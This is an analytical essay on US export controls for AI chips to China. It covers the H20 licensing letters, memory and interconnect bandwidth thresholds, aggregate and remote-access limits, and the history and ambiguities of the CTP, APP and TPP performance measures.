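In April 2025 the Institute for Progress urged BIS to stop H20 sales to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s, which the institute estimated at about 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock of them. The institute conceded that the H20 was not particularly fast at training but argued that it was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, which had become essential to frontier development. It added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have made chips for American buyers. It also thought the buyers of the H20s would probably break an existing rule on Chinese supercomputers.

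The 20 per cent figure comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who published it when Nvidia had samples of the H20 but had not begun mass production, so it can't be based on the chip's use in data centres. It is still plausible for decode, because the H20's memory bandwidth is also about 20 per cent higher than the H100's. It does not apply to prefill, where the H20's lower arithmetic throughput matters much more.

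Nvidia had the opposite interest. In a quarterly report that May, it warned that it might be unable to make a competitive product that the government would approve, and would then be shut out of China's data-centre market. China's loss would depend on how well Huawei could replace Nvidia's chips. The institute expected Huawei's new Ascend 910C to reach about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and estimated that Huawei had parts for only around a million of them. If those estimates were right, a ban would have deprived Chinese companies of a good deal of inference capacity in the short run. The estimates are a weaker guide to later years, when Huawei might have found other supplies.

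The institute proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM if the HBM would need a licence when sold separately, which would reuse an existing threshold. Or it could make total memory bandwidth a control parameter for chips, alongside TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust as technology changed.

### The letters of April 2025

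BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as well as any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the new controls also covered AMD's MI308.

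The numerical limits came out through Intel, which told its Chinese customers about them in an email. The Financial Times reported the email, and both investingLive and The Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China* repeat the same figures. A chip needed a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- total DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
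- input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s
- a total of at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together

These reports all come from a single source and are good evidence of what Intel told its customers, but they don't give the government's definitions of the two bandwidths. They are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description, which, read literally, would put the memory threshold at the H20's own 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times Intel's figure. Under either account, the H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth. Its NVLink connection runs at up to 900 GB/s, so the interconnect condition alone would probably not have covered it.

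The third condition, a combined limit, prevents a chip from approaching both of the separate limits at once. Under the separate limits alone, a designer could offer a chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,099 GB/s of link bandwidth, for a total of 2,498 GB/s. Under the combined limit, a chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth, and a chip with 1,099 GB/s of link bandwidth can have only about 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

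A combined limit also makes it pointless to relabel one kind of bandwidth as the other. A processor can fetch data from memory beside it or, over its links, from memory attached to another chip. Under separate limits, a designer who had used up the memory allowance could move some of the memory to the far end of a link and use the link allowance as well. Under a combined limit, both kinds of bandwidth count towards the same total. This total is crude because it weights them equally, although memory bandwidth matters more for decode on a few chips and link bandwidth may matter more for tensor parallelism.

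The government loosened the restriction in July 2025, when it began issuing H20 licences. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended that month.

### The thresholds of January 2026

The April limits determined whether a chip needed a licence, while the January 2026 rule sets limits that determine which licence applications qualify for case-by-case review. Those limits are a TPP of 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter also has to meet several other conditions.

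The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 has about 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which suggests that BIS set the limits to admit it. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both limits.

For chips like these, the memory limit adds little to the compute limit. It matters more for a chip that combines modest processing power with the newest memory, as the H20 did. A successor to the H20 with 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would not qualify for case-by-case review, even if its TPP were far below 21,000.

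The rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined data rate between the chip and all its DRAM, including both HBM in the same package and the cheaper graphics memory beside it. Interconnect bandwidth is the combined data rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except connections to other chips in the same package. The DRAM total must include all traffic with DRAM, except traffic with remote DRAM that the exporter has already counted as interconnect bandwidth.

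Under those definitions, all memory traffic counts exactly once. But the January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. It only requires exporters to state the figure and an independent laboratory to confirm it. The 6,500 GB/s limit therefore excludes memory at the far end of a link, which a combined limit like the one in April would cover. Remote memory is usually slower to reach, so this gap may not matter much for today's chips, but it gives designers a reason to make remote memory faster.

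The rule's practical effect also depended on whether China allowed the imports. The law firm Covington (2026) noted reports that the Chinese government had told companies it would not approve H200 imports except in specific cases, such as for research institutions.

### Products that move data for other reasons

Critics of bandwidth limits object that they would catch products nobody wants to control, because AI chips are not the only products that move data quickly. Switch chips, which move data through data-centre networks, are the clearest example. The fastest handle thousands of gigabytes per second, far above any link limit that BIS has used. Gaming cards are a less clear case. The RTX 4090's memory bandwidth of about 1,008 GB/s is below the April limit of 1,400 GB/s. But the RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia made for Chinese gamers in 2025, has 1,792 GB/s, so a memory limit at that level would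 catch it.

A limit on link bandwidth can exempt network switches by applying only to chips that also perform a certain amount of arithmetic. Like the 2022 rule, this would require a chip to meet both conditions, but the arithmetic threshold can be low enough that no useful AI chip could get below it. A designer could then avoid the rule only by slowing the links, which is what the regulator wants. The link threshold would still have to be low enough for the loss of speed to matter.

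BIS could avoid catching gaming cards by limiting the control to chips designed or marketed for data centres, as the Institute for Progress suggested in its proposal on packaged HBM. This relies on a judgement about the product, as the 2023 exemption for gaming cards does. Catching such cards may not be a mistake, however, because decode runs well on any card with fast memory and enough room for the model, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

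The HBM control is less likely to restrict harmless products because its threshold lies above the bandwidth density of ordinary memory. BIS acknowledged that some HBM goes into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI. Once a manufacturer has built the memory into another product, the controls on that product apply instead, so a harmless device doesn't need a licence just because it contains HBM.

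## The case for limits that look beyond the single chip

A buyer who can't get a fast chip can write better software or buy more slow chips. A limit on one chip's compute or bandwidth prevents neither. Some critics therefore think hardware thresholds are futile. Others would still measure chips, but would tie the threshold to what China can make itself or add up the chips in a data centre or a whole country.

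### Better software on weaker chips

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, based their argument in *Whack-a-Chip* mainly on Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched leading open models on several benchmarks. Tencent wrote in its project notes that it trained the model on Nvidia H20s, which it could buy legally.

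The researchers also looked for signs of the hardware in Tencent's training code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation, and a method of passing data between GPUs that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features can't distinguish an H20 from an H100, so the claim about the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement. However, Tencent had openly named restricted A100s as the hardware for another model that year.

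Several techniques made the H20 more useful. Hunyuan-Large's mixture-of-experts design reduced the arithmetic for each token. Training mostly in 16-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times faster than training in 32-bit on an A100. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library divided the weights, gradients and running averages among the chips. Each H20 had 96 GB of memory to hold its share, compared with 80 GB on the usual H100. The researchers concluded that developers can sidestep TPP thresholds with more efficient software, and called the controls "leaky proxies".

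The evidence shows only that the 2023 thresholds did not stop Tencent, a leading Chinese company, from training a competitive model. How much they slowed Tencent down is unclear because the paper doesn't report how many H20s it used or for how long. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's peak at 16 bits is 148 trillion operations per second, about 15 per cent of the H100's. Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100.

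*Whack-a-Chip* is more persuasive on gaming cards. Nvidia's driver software blocks direct transfers between them, which makes them less useful in clusters. In June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released modified drivers that removed the block on the RTX 4090. So a regulator who exempts gaming cards partly because they work badly together is relying on a software restriction that programmers can remove.

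The Berkeley researchers expected tighter thresholds to fail as well, because manufacturers would design new chips just below them. They proposed that the government identify harmful uses of AI, maintain benchmarks for those uses and train its own models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve. These steps would help officials judge whether a control was working but would not keep any computing power from China.

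### Who gains from efficient software

Aarne and Petrie (2025) reply indirectly to the futility argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which studies security devices that would prove how owners use their AI chips. An international agreement on such devices would need a definition of an AI chip, just as an export rule does. Aarne and Petrie think an imperfect definition would be good enough.

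Like the defenders of a compute limit, Aarne and Petrie point out that better algorithms also help those with the most computing power. A company with ten times as much computing power as its rival can use the same methods and keep its tenfold lead. They expect companies with more computing power to stay ahead and to use their better models to defend against weaker ones.

Whether this answers *Whack-a-Chip* depends on what the control is for. If the United States wants to stay ahead, it can tolerate efficiency gains that both sides share. If it wants to keep China from gaining a particular military capability, those gains are a serious problem, because each one reduces the hardware needed to reach it, so a fixed threshold can only delay China.

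Aarne and Petrie also cite the October 2023 thresholds as a partial success, because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. Smugglers would have little business if the legal chips were as good as the smuggled ones. But Chinese companies also placed large orders for H20s, so they could still buy useful chips legally. More recently, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems. This is evidence that hardware still matters, since good programmers could not make up for every fault in it, although the newspaper's report concerns reliability more than speed.

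### A threshold that follows China's best chip

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess which AI chips China could make domestically at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would compare American chips with the best of these on TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than that Chinese chip.

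Moolenaar wanted Chinese companies to keep buying American hardware without getting much more capability than they could get at home. He objected to thresholds based on American progress, such as a rule allowing China to buy the fourth-best American chip. Such a threshold rises whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip, even if Chinese manufacturers have made no progress.

The letter doesn't define a marginal improvement or explain how to combine the four comparisons. Both omissions could affect whether the H20 would pass when compared with Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Moolenaar named as China's leading AI chip. The 910C has a published TPP of about 12,000 and memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s. The H20 has a TPP of only 2,368 but memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, a quarter more, so it would pass easily on compute and probably fail on memory. If a chip had to pass all four comparisons, designers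 could not offset a high score on one with a low score on another.

Moolenaar later introduced the SCALE Act, a bill that would allow chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of the best Chinese ones. If that margin applied to memory bandwidth and the 910C were the benchmark, the limit would be 3,520 GB/s, which both the H20 and the H200 exceed. The choice of benchmark is also debatable. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. An official who thought 200,000 too few to count as commercial scale would have to choose a weaker chip as the benchmark.

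The letter paired the rolling threshold with a cap on China's total computing power at 10 per cent of the American total. Moolenaar wanted to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". Chinese-made chips and imports would both count towards the cap, and BIS could refuse a licence because of what a sale would add to China's total.

Whether China already exceeds such a cap depends on whether the cap counts chips or computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or 32 per cent as many. The gap in computing power is wider because American chips are faster on average. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends an American advantage of 8 or 9 to 1 and describes this as a bit below the current ratio, which would put China's computing power at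 close to 10 per cent of America's.

CSIS also objects that national totals don't show whether China can concentrate enough of its computing power in one place. A country could stay under the cap and still give most of its chips to a single developer. The SCALE Act keeps the rolling threshold but moves away from the 10 per cent cap.

### Limits on a total

BIS has used one aggregate limit since October 2022. Its rule on Chinese supercomputers covers systems that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule can apply even to chips below the per-chip thresholds. According to an editor's note in the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the government told Nvidia in 2025 that H20 exports broke the supercomputer restrictions.

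Totals became much more important in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close partners. It kept the strict treatment of China and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country would have received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which BIS could have doubled if the country's government gave security assurances.

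The allocation limited the chips installed in a country at any one time, so a chip that failed or left the country no longer counted. Companies that met BIS's security conditions had separate, larger allocations in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these larger allocations at roughly the size of the clusters that had been enough for the most advanced models a year earlier. It also exempted small orders, up to a yearly total for each buyer.

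The table expresses these limits as numbers of Nvidia H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832, and includes the threshold from the November 2026 remote-access rule.

| Limit | Total TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
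| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |
| Remote access, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the country allocations as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer. If there were fewer surplus chips around the world, fewer could reach China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, objected that the quotas would cover mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including consumer products as well as those for data centres (SIA, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling or only reduced sales.

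The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 has a simpler aggregate limit. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. CNAS (2026) estimates this would allow up to 850,000 H200s. BIS can apply the limit by counting chips because it only compares shipments of the same product. But each newly approved product gets its own allowance, so the limit doesn't cap China's total computing power.

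In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and, in the same document, introduced an aggregate limit on remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommendation systems of the kind online shops and social media companies use.

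The conversion to H200s is a single division:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre would exceed the threshold by providing 758 H200s or 2,404 A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992 each. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP amounts to 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips running at 40 per cent of that peak would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the scale that CSIS associates with GPT-4.

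An operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the total covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

The per-chip thresholds still matter because the new rule covers only chips and computers that already fall under ECCN 3A090 or the related entry for computers. For example, a data centre with more than 6,000 Nvidia V100s would exceed 12 million TPP, but exporting the chips to it would not require a licence under this rule because the V100 is not in 3A090.

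### Which numbers can be added

A per-chip limit only requires comparing one chip with a threshold, but an aggregate limit requires an additive metric, one whose values for individual chips sum to a useful measure of the whole group.

TPP passes this test fairly well. It can be added across chips from different manufacturers or generations. One hundred H200s and one hundred A100s have a combined TPP of 2,082,400, which measures the most arithmetic all 200 could do at once if they worked on separate jobs. The sum doesn't show whether they can work together on one model.

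How far developers can combine chips is less certain. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the National Security Council in 2024, called it "a big question". He put the gap between the best American and Chinese chips at around four to one, so about four Chinese chips would match one American chip on paper, before counting the time they lose exchanging data.

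Adding the performance densities of several chips gives a meaningless total. If a chip is split into four, each piece has the original density, so the sum quadruples even though the amount of silicon and arithmetic is the same. It is more sensible to divide total TPP by total die area. For one H100 and one A100, this gives 20,824 ÷ 1,640, or about 12.7. A thousand such pairs also give about 12.7, so a regulator can't use the result to limit how many chips someone owns.

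The sum of its chips' link speeds is a poor measure of how well a cluster is connected. Suppose 16 chips each have 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, for a total of 14,400 GB/s. If a switch connects them all at full speed, any eight can exchange data with the other eight at 7,200 GB/s. If the owner instead builds two separate groups of eight, the total is still 14,400 GB/s, but no data can pass between the groups. Network engineers measure this difference with *bisection bandwidth*, the lowest rate at which two halves of a network can communicate, across all the ways of dividing it in half. Bisection bandwidth depends on the cables and switches as well as the chips, and the owner can change it after delivery.

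Memory bandwidth is a better candidate for adding up across chips. The sum is the total rate at which the chips can read their own memory, which limits how fast they can generate text for many users in decode. But the diffusion rule did not add up memory bandwidth. For some exports of weaker chips to China, BIS asked for the memory bandwidth of the items and, if they were going into a cluster, the combined TPP of all the chips in that cluster.

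A limit on a data centre's total TPP also leaves memory bandwidth uncontrolled, as a per-chip TPP limit does. Suppose a regulator limited a data centre to 12 million TPP and counted every chip, including those outside 3A090. The operator could install 757 H200s with a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.6 million GB/s, or 5,067 H20s with about 20 million GB/s. The H20s would cost more to buy and house, but together they could read from memory more than five times as fast during decode.

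## Can exporters and regulators calculate the same number?

A limit on a chip or a data centre works only if the exporter and the regulator calculate the same figure for the same hardware. US officials have introduced four measures of computing speed for export controls since 1991, and each left exporters with questions about how to calculate it.

### The measures of 1991 and 2006

The first, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. It gave less credit for arithmetic on shorter numbers by multiplying each processor's speed by a word-length factor:

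factor = 1/3 + (word length in bits ÷ 96)

CTP counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. (TPP discounts short numbers more, giving a 16-bit operation a quarter of the credit of a 64-bit one.) If a computer had several processors, CTP counted the first in full and discounted the others, more steeply if slow data channels connected them. Interconnect speed was therefore already part of the rating in 1991.

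CTP became harder to apply as processors grew more complex. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the calculation sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design, and that even with those details experts had trouble agreeing on the answer. CTP also overrated systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group, accepted it unanimously.

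The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect in the United States in April 2006. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. BIS wanted a rating that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Exporters could usually calculate it from the manufacturer's published literature.

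Exporters still had to decide which processors to add together. The guide illustrates this with two machines whose AMD processors run at the same speed. In a cluster connected by Ethernet, the exporter counted only the four processors in a single node, so the rating was 0.00624 WT regardless of how many nodes the cluster had. In a Cray XT3 supercomputer, which used a proprietary network, the exporter counted all 4,096 processors, for a rating of 6.39 WT. An Ethernet cluster with as many processors would have had about a thousandth of that rating. This rule spared exporters from measuring link speeds, but it made the rating depend on whether the network was proprietary or an industry standard. InfiniBand, now common in AI clusters, counted as an industry standard.

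APP is of little use for AI chips because it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A chip without 64-bit floating-point units scores zero, no matter how fast it trains a model. BIS still uses APP for computers, with a threshold of 70 WT, and Intel still publishes APP values for its processors. When a commenter asked how this threshold related to the one for AI chips, BIS replied that APP describes performance across several chips, while ECCN 3A090 describes the performance of one.

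### What counts as an operation

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the October 2022 rule, and several were about how to calculate the numbers in 3A090. One complaint was that the rule never defined "operations". One commenter also asked whether "bit-manipulation operations", which the rule counted, meant any kind of data processing. If so, a component for a network router might qualify as an AI chip. BIS answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router as a computer. This answer helped router makers, but it relied on the type of product and left the definition as vague as before.

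The rule also had a separate count for hardware that does not execute instructions, such as artificial neurons built into a circuit. According to BIS, a unit with N inputs performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output. Read literally, this gives a multiply-accumulate unit five operations, because it has three inputs, whereas a datasheet would count two. Programmable chips were also difficult to count because they have no fixed arithmetic until a customer configures them. A commenter suggested a practical manual. BIS and its technical advisory committee considered writing one, but decided to simplify the rule instead. The resulting TPP formula counts only multiply-accumulates.

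BIS gave a much worse answer when asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. It replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", although it had deleted the parameter from that entry, and referred to the new technical notes for greater clarity. Those notes explain only TPP and performance density. BIS may have drafted the reply before it decided to drop the limit.

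The parameter remained in the lower entry, 3A991.p, at 150 GB/s, but exporters had even less guidance on how to calculate it. In 2022 BIS had told them to use the highest rate in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but the 2023 notes to this entry omit that instruction.

Without a specified calculation method, two careful exporters could get different numbers for the same chip. The A100's NVLink connection carries 600 GB/s counting both directions, and its expansion slot adds about 64 GB/s. Suppose a designer had cut NVLink to 550 GB/s. The chip would have been below the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s if only NVLink counted, but above it, at about 614 GB/s, if the slot counted too. The 2022 rule's phrase "all inputs and outputs" suggests that the slot counted. The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026 expressly includes connections over a system's peripheral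 bus, such as an expansion slot.

### One chip under different conventions

The A100 shows how much counting conventions alone can change a chip's rating. Its arithmetic units multiply 16-bit numbers but usually add the products to a 32-bit total, because rounding every partial sum to 16 bits would lose accuracy. In 2022 BIS defined an operation's bit length as the length of its longest input or output, but in 2023 it switched to the length of the longest number being multiplied. Nvidia also advertises twice the normal speed for sparse matrices, but neither version of the rule counts that increase.

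| Bit length used | Matrices | Trillion operations per second × bits | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (inputs) | Dense | 312 × 16 | 4,992 |
| 32 (output) | Dense | 312 × 32 | 9,984 |
| 16 (inputs) | Sparse | 624 × 16 | 9,984 |
| 32 (output) | Sparse | 624 × 32 | 19,968 |

The highest rating for the same chip is four times the lowest. The first row follows the 2023 rule, and the second follows a literal reading of the 2022 rule. The A100 exceeds 4,800 in every row, so the choice of method would not have changed its status. It would have mattered for a chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second, which scores 3,200 if the calculation uses the 16-bit length of its inputs and 6,400 if it uses the 32-bit length of its output. BIS's own 2022 example, in which 300 trillion operations at 16 bits score 4,800, is correct only if the output is also 16 bits long.

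Counting by output also defeats the purpose of weighting by bit length. The A100 multiplies 8-bit integers at 624 trillion operations per second and adds the products to a 32-bit total, as it does with 16-bit numbers. It scores 4,992 at both 8 and 16 bits when counted by input length, but counting by output length makes its 8-bit score twice its 16-bit score. The 2023 change therefore made TPP clearer and more consistent, and two exporters who follow the new notes should both get 4,992 for an A100.

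### Die area, links and memory

To calculate performance density, an exporter also needs the area of the chip's dies, which manufacturers often leave off their specification sheets. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products and could not find the die area for some of them. The designer knows this area, but a distributor or a customs officer may have to ask for it, or open the package and measure the dies.

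They also have to know how the manufacturer made each die, because only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area used to calculate performance density. Suppose a chip with a TPP of 4,700 has a processor die of 750 square millimetres and a separate die of 200 square millimetres that handles its connections. If the second die has older, planar transistors, the performance density is 4,700 ÷ 750, or 6.3, and the chip falls under 3A090.a. If the second die has non-planar transistors, the density is 4,700 ÷ 950, or 4.9, and the chip falls under the more lenient 3A090.b. Both versions can have the same speed and outside dimensions, so an inspector could not use those measurements to determine which rule applies.

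Interconnect bandwidth is difficult to rate because a chip may be capable of a higher speed than the one set at the factory. BIS has handled such cases in two ways. In 2006, it told exporters to calculate a computer's APP as shipped, even if the manufacturer could unlock more performance later for a fee, and to recalculate it after an upgrade. In 2022, it took the stricter approach of covering chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed.

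The stricter test is harder to check because someone must know what every firmware setting could do. Intel's 2021 Alder Lake processors illustrate the problem, although the case concerned arithmetic rather than links. CSET reports that Intel first disabled a set of vector instructions through microcode, a layer of software inside the processor, and later fused them off physically. A simple performance test would show the same loss in both cases, but only the microcode lock might be undone by new software.

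Memory bandwidth is the easiest of the four numbers to check. An exporter multiplies the number of data wires between the processor and its memory by the speed of each wire. The RTX 4090 has 384 wires that each carry 21 gigabits per second, which comes to 8,064 gigabits, or 1,008 GB, per second. Specification sheets usually give the bandwidth, and often the number of wires and their speed too.

The remaining uncertainty is how to count memory that a chip reaches over its links. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter can count the bandwidth to that memory as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Suppose a chip has 6,000 GB/s to its own memory and 900 GB/s to memory elsewhere. Its total memory bandwidth is 6,900 GB/s if the exporter includes the remote memory, which is over the limit of 6,500 GB/s, and 6,000 GB/s if the exporter doesn't. Because the rule sets no limit on interconnect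 bandwidth, the exporter has a strong incentive to count the remote memory as interconnect.

For chips under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to confirm the TPP, both bandwidths and the amount of memory in the package before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter also has to report the chip's peak power consumption and explain any changes to its specifications since launch.

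Testing makes it riskier to understate a figure, but it can't fully verify TPP, which is a theoretical peak that real programs don't reach. A test program that runs faster than the declared TPP allows shows that the declaration is false, but the declaration may still be too low if the program runs slower. The laboratory would also have to confirm how many arithmetic units the chip has and their maximum clock speed.

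### A transistor count for foundries

A company that designs a chip can calculate its TPP, but the foundry that makes the dies and the company that packages them may know neither the final clock speed nor who the product is for. BIS first gave foundries a warning sign. According to CSET, a foundry that found both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors in a customer's design had to investigate further.

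In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packagers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which responded to public requests for more guidance, requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. An April 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) summarised the three ways of doing so, which involve a designer that BIS has approved, a designer that meets the criteria for an "authorized" one, or an approved packaging company.

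If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the presumption does not apply when an approved packaging company attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

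Transistor count suits manufacturers because they can estimate it from what they already know. They multiply the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process fits into a square millimetre, and add up the results. They don't need to understand the design or trust the customer's account of it.

Transistor count is a much looser guide to AI performance than TPP, because transistors also make up caches, graphics circuits and connections. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A smaller chip with the same ratio and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, so it would pass the transistor test despite exceeding the 4,800 TPP threshold. A large network chip could fail the test while being nearly useless for AI. Wrongly failing a chip means extra time and paperwork for the manufacturer, but wrongly passing one could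 let a restricted chip reach China if nobody else calculates its TPP.

BIS has since put more weight on who designed the chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Which ways remain depends on where the designer is located or where its parent company is headquartered.

### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

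An exporter and a regulator can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a chip needs a licence, because the rule also depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. If the maker did, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 7 falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for China. Otherwise, it is outside 3A090 altogether. At a TPP of 5,000, a data-centre chip requires a licence application, while other chips can go through the notification procedure.

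A company chooses how to advertise its chips, but it can't free a data-centre chip from the control just by advertising it to gamers, because the test covers chips designed or marketed for data centres. The test also doesn't depend on how buyers use the chip, so a gaming card doesn't become a data-centre product when someone builds a cluster from it.

The thresholds can also cover products BIS probably wasn't thinking of, such as CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most ordinary software. BIS left CPUs off its list of example chips in 3A090 but included them in the list for the lower entry. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years. However, the list only gives examples, so a CPU that meets the technical description still needs a licence.

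Some already meet it, because designers have been adding units for matrix multiplication. CSET found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for the notification procedure. These results partly reflect real AI capability. Alibaba Cloud, for example, advertises Intel's fifth-generation Xeons as a workable alternative to dedicated AI chips for inference.

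CPU makers rarely publish the number of operations per second that the rule requires, so an exporter has to calculate it:

operations per second = number of cores × operations per core per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The last term, clock speed, is a problem because a CPU has both a base speed that it can sustain and a higher boost speed that it reaches when power and cooling allow. Suppose a data-centre CPU has 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of die. At a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,992 and its density is 1.3, so it falls outside 3A090. At a boost speed of 2.9 billion, its TPP is 3,041 and its density is 2.0, which puts it in 3A090.b.

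BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum suggests using the boost speed. CSET used the highest speed that all cores can reach together, where the manufacturer gave one, but noted that owners can run some CPUs faster. It recommended that BIS publish a standard method. Doing so would take BIS little effort and settle cases like the one above.

### Measuring computation in bits of information

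*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) argues that all these measures share the deeper fault of counting operations and then correcting for the type of number. It proposes treating a computation as a communication channel and measuring how much information passes through it.

They use *mutual information*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication that describes how much a channel's output reveals about its input. A chip's capacity is the highest mutual information per operation that any mix of inputs could produce, multiplied by the number of operations per second. Exact values are hard to calculate, so Hawkins and Vuduc suggest an approximation:

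bits per operation ≈ the smaller of (total bits in the inputs) and (total bits in the outputs)

A comparison of two numbers has only two possible results, so it counts for at most one bit, however long the numbers are. When an A100 multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit result, the operation counts for 32 bits. At 156 trillion multiplications per second, the A100's capacity is 4,992 trillion bits per second, the same figure as its TPP. The two figures match because TPP includes a factor of 2 to count one multiplication and one addition, and a multiplication also happens to have two inputs. The proposal gives a theoretical reason for a weighting that BIS had arrived at by trial and error.

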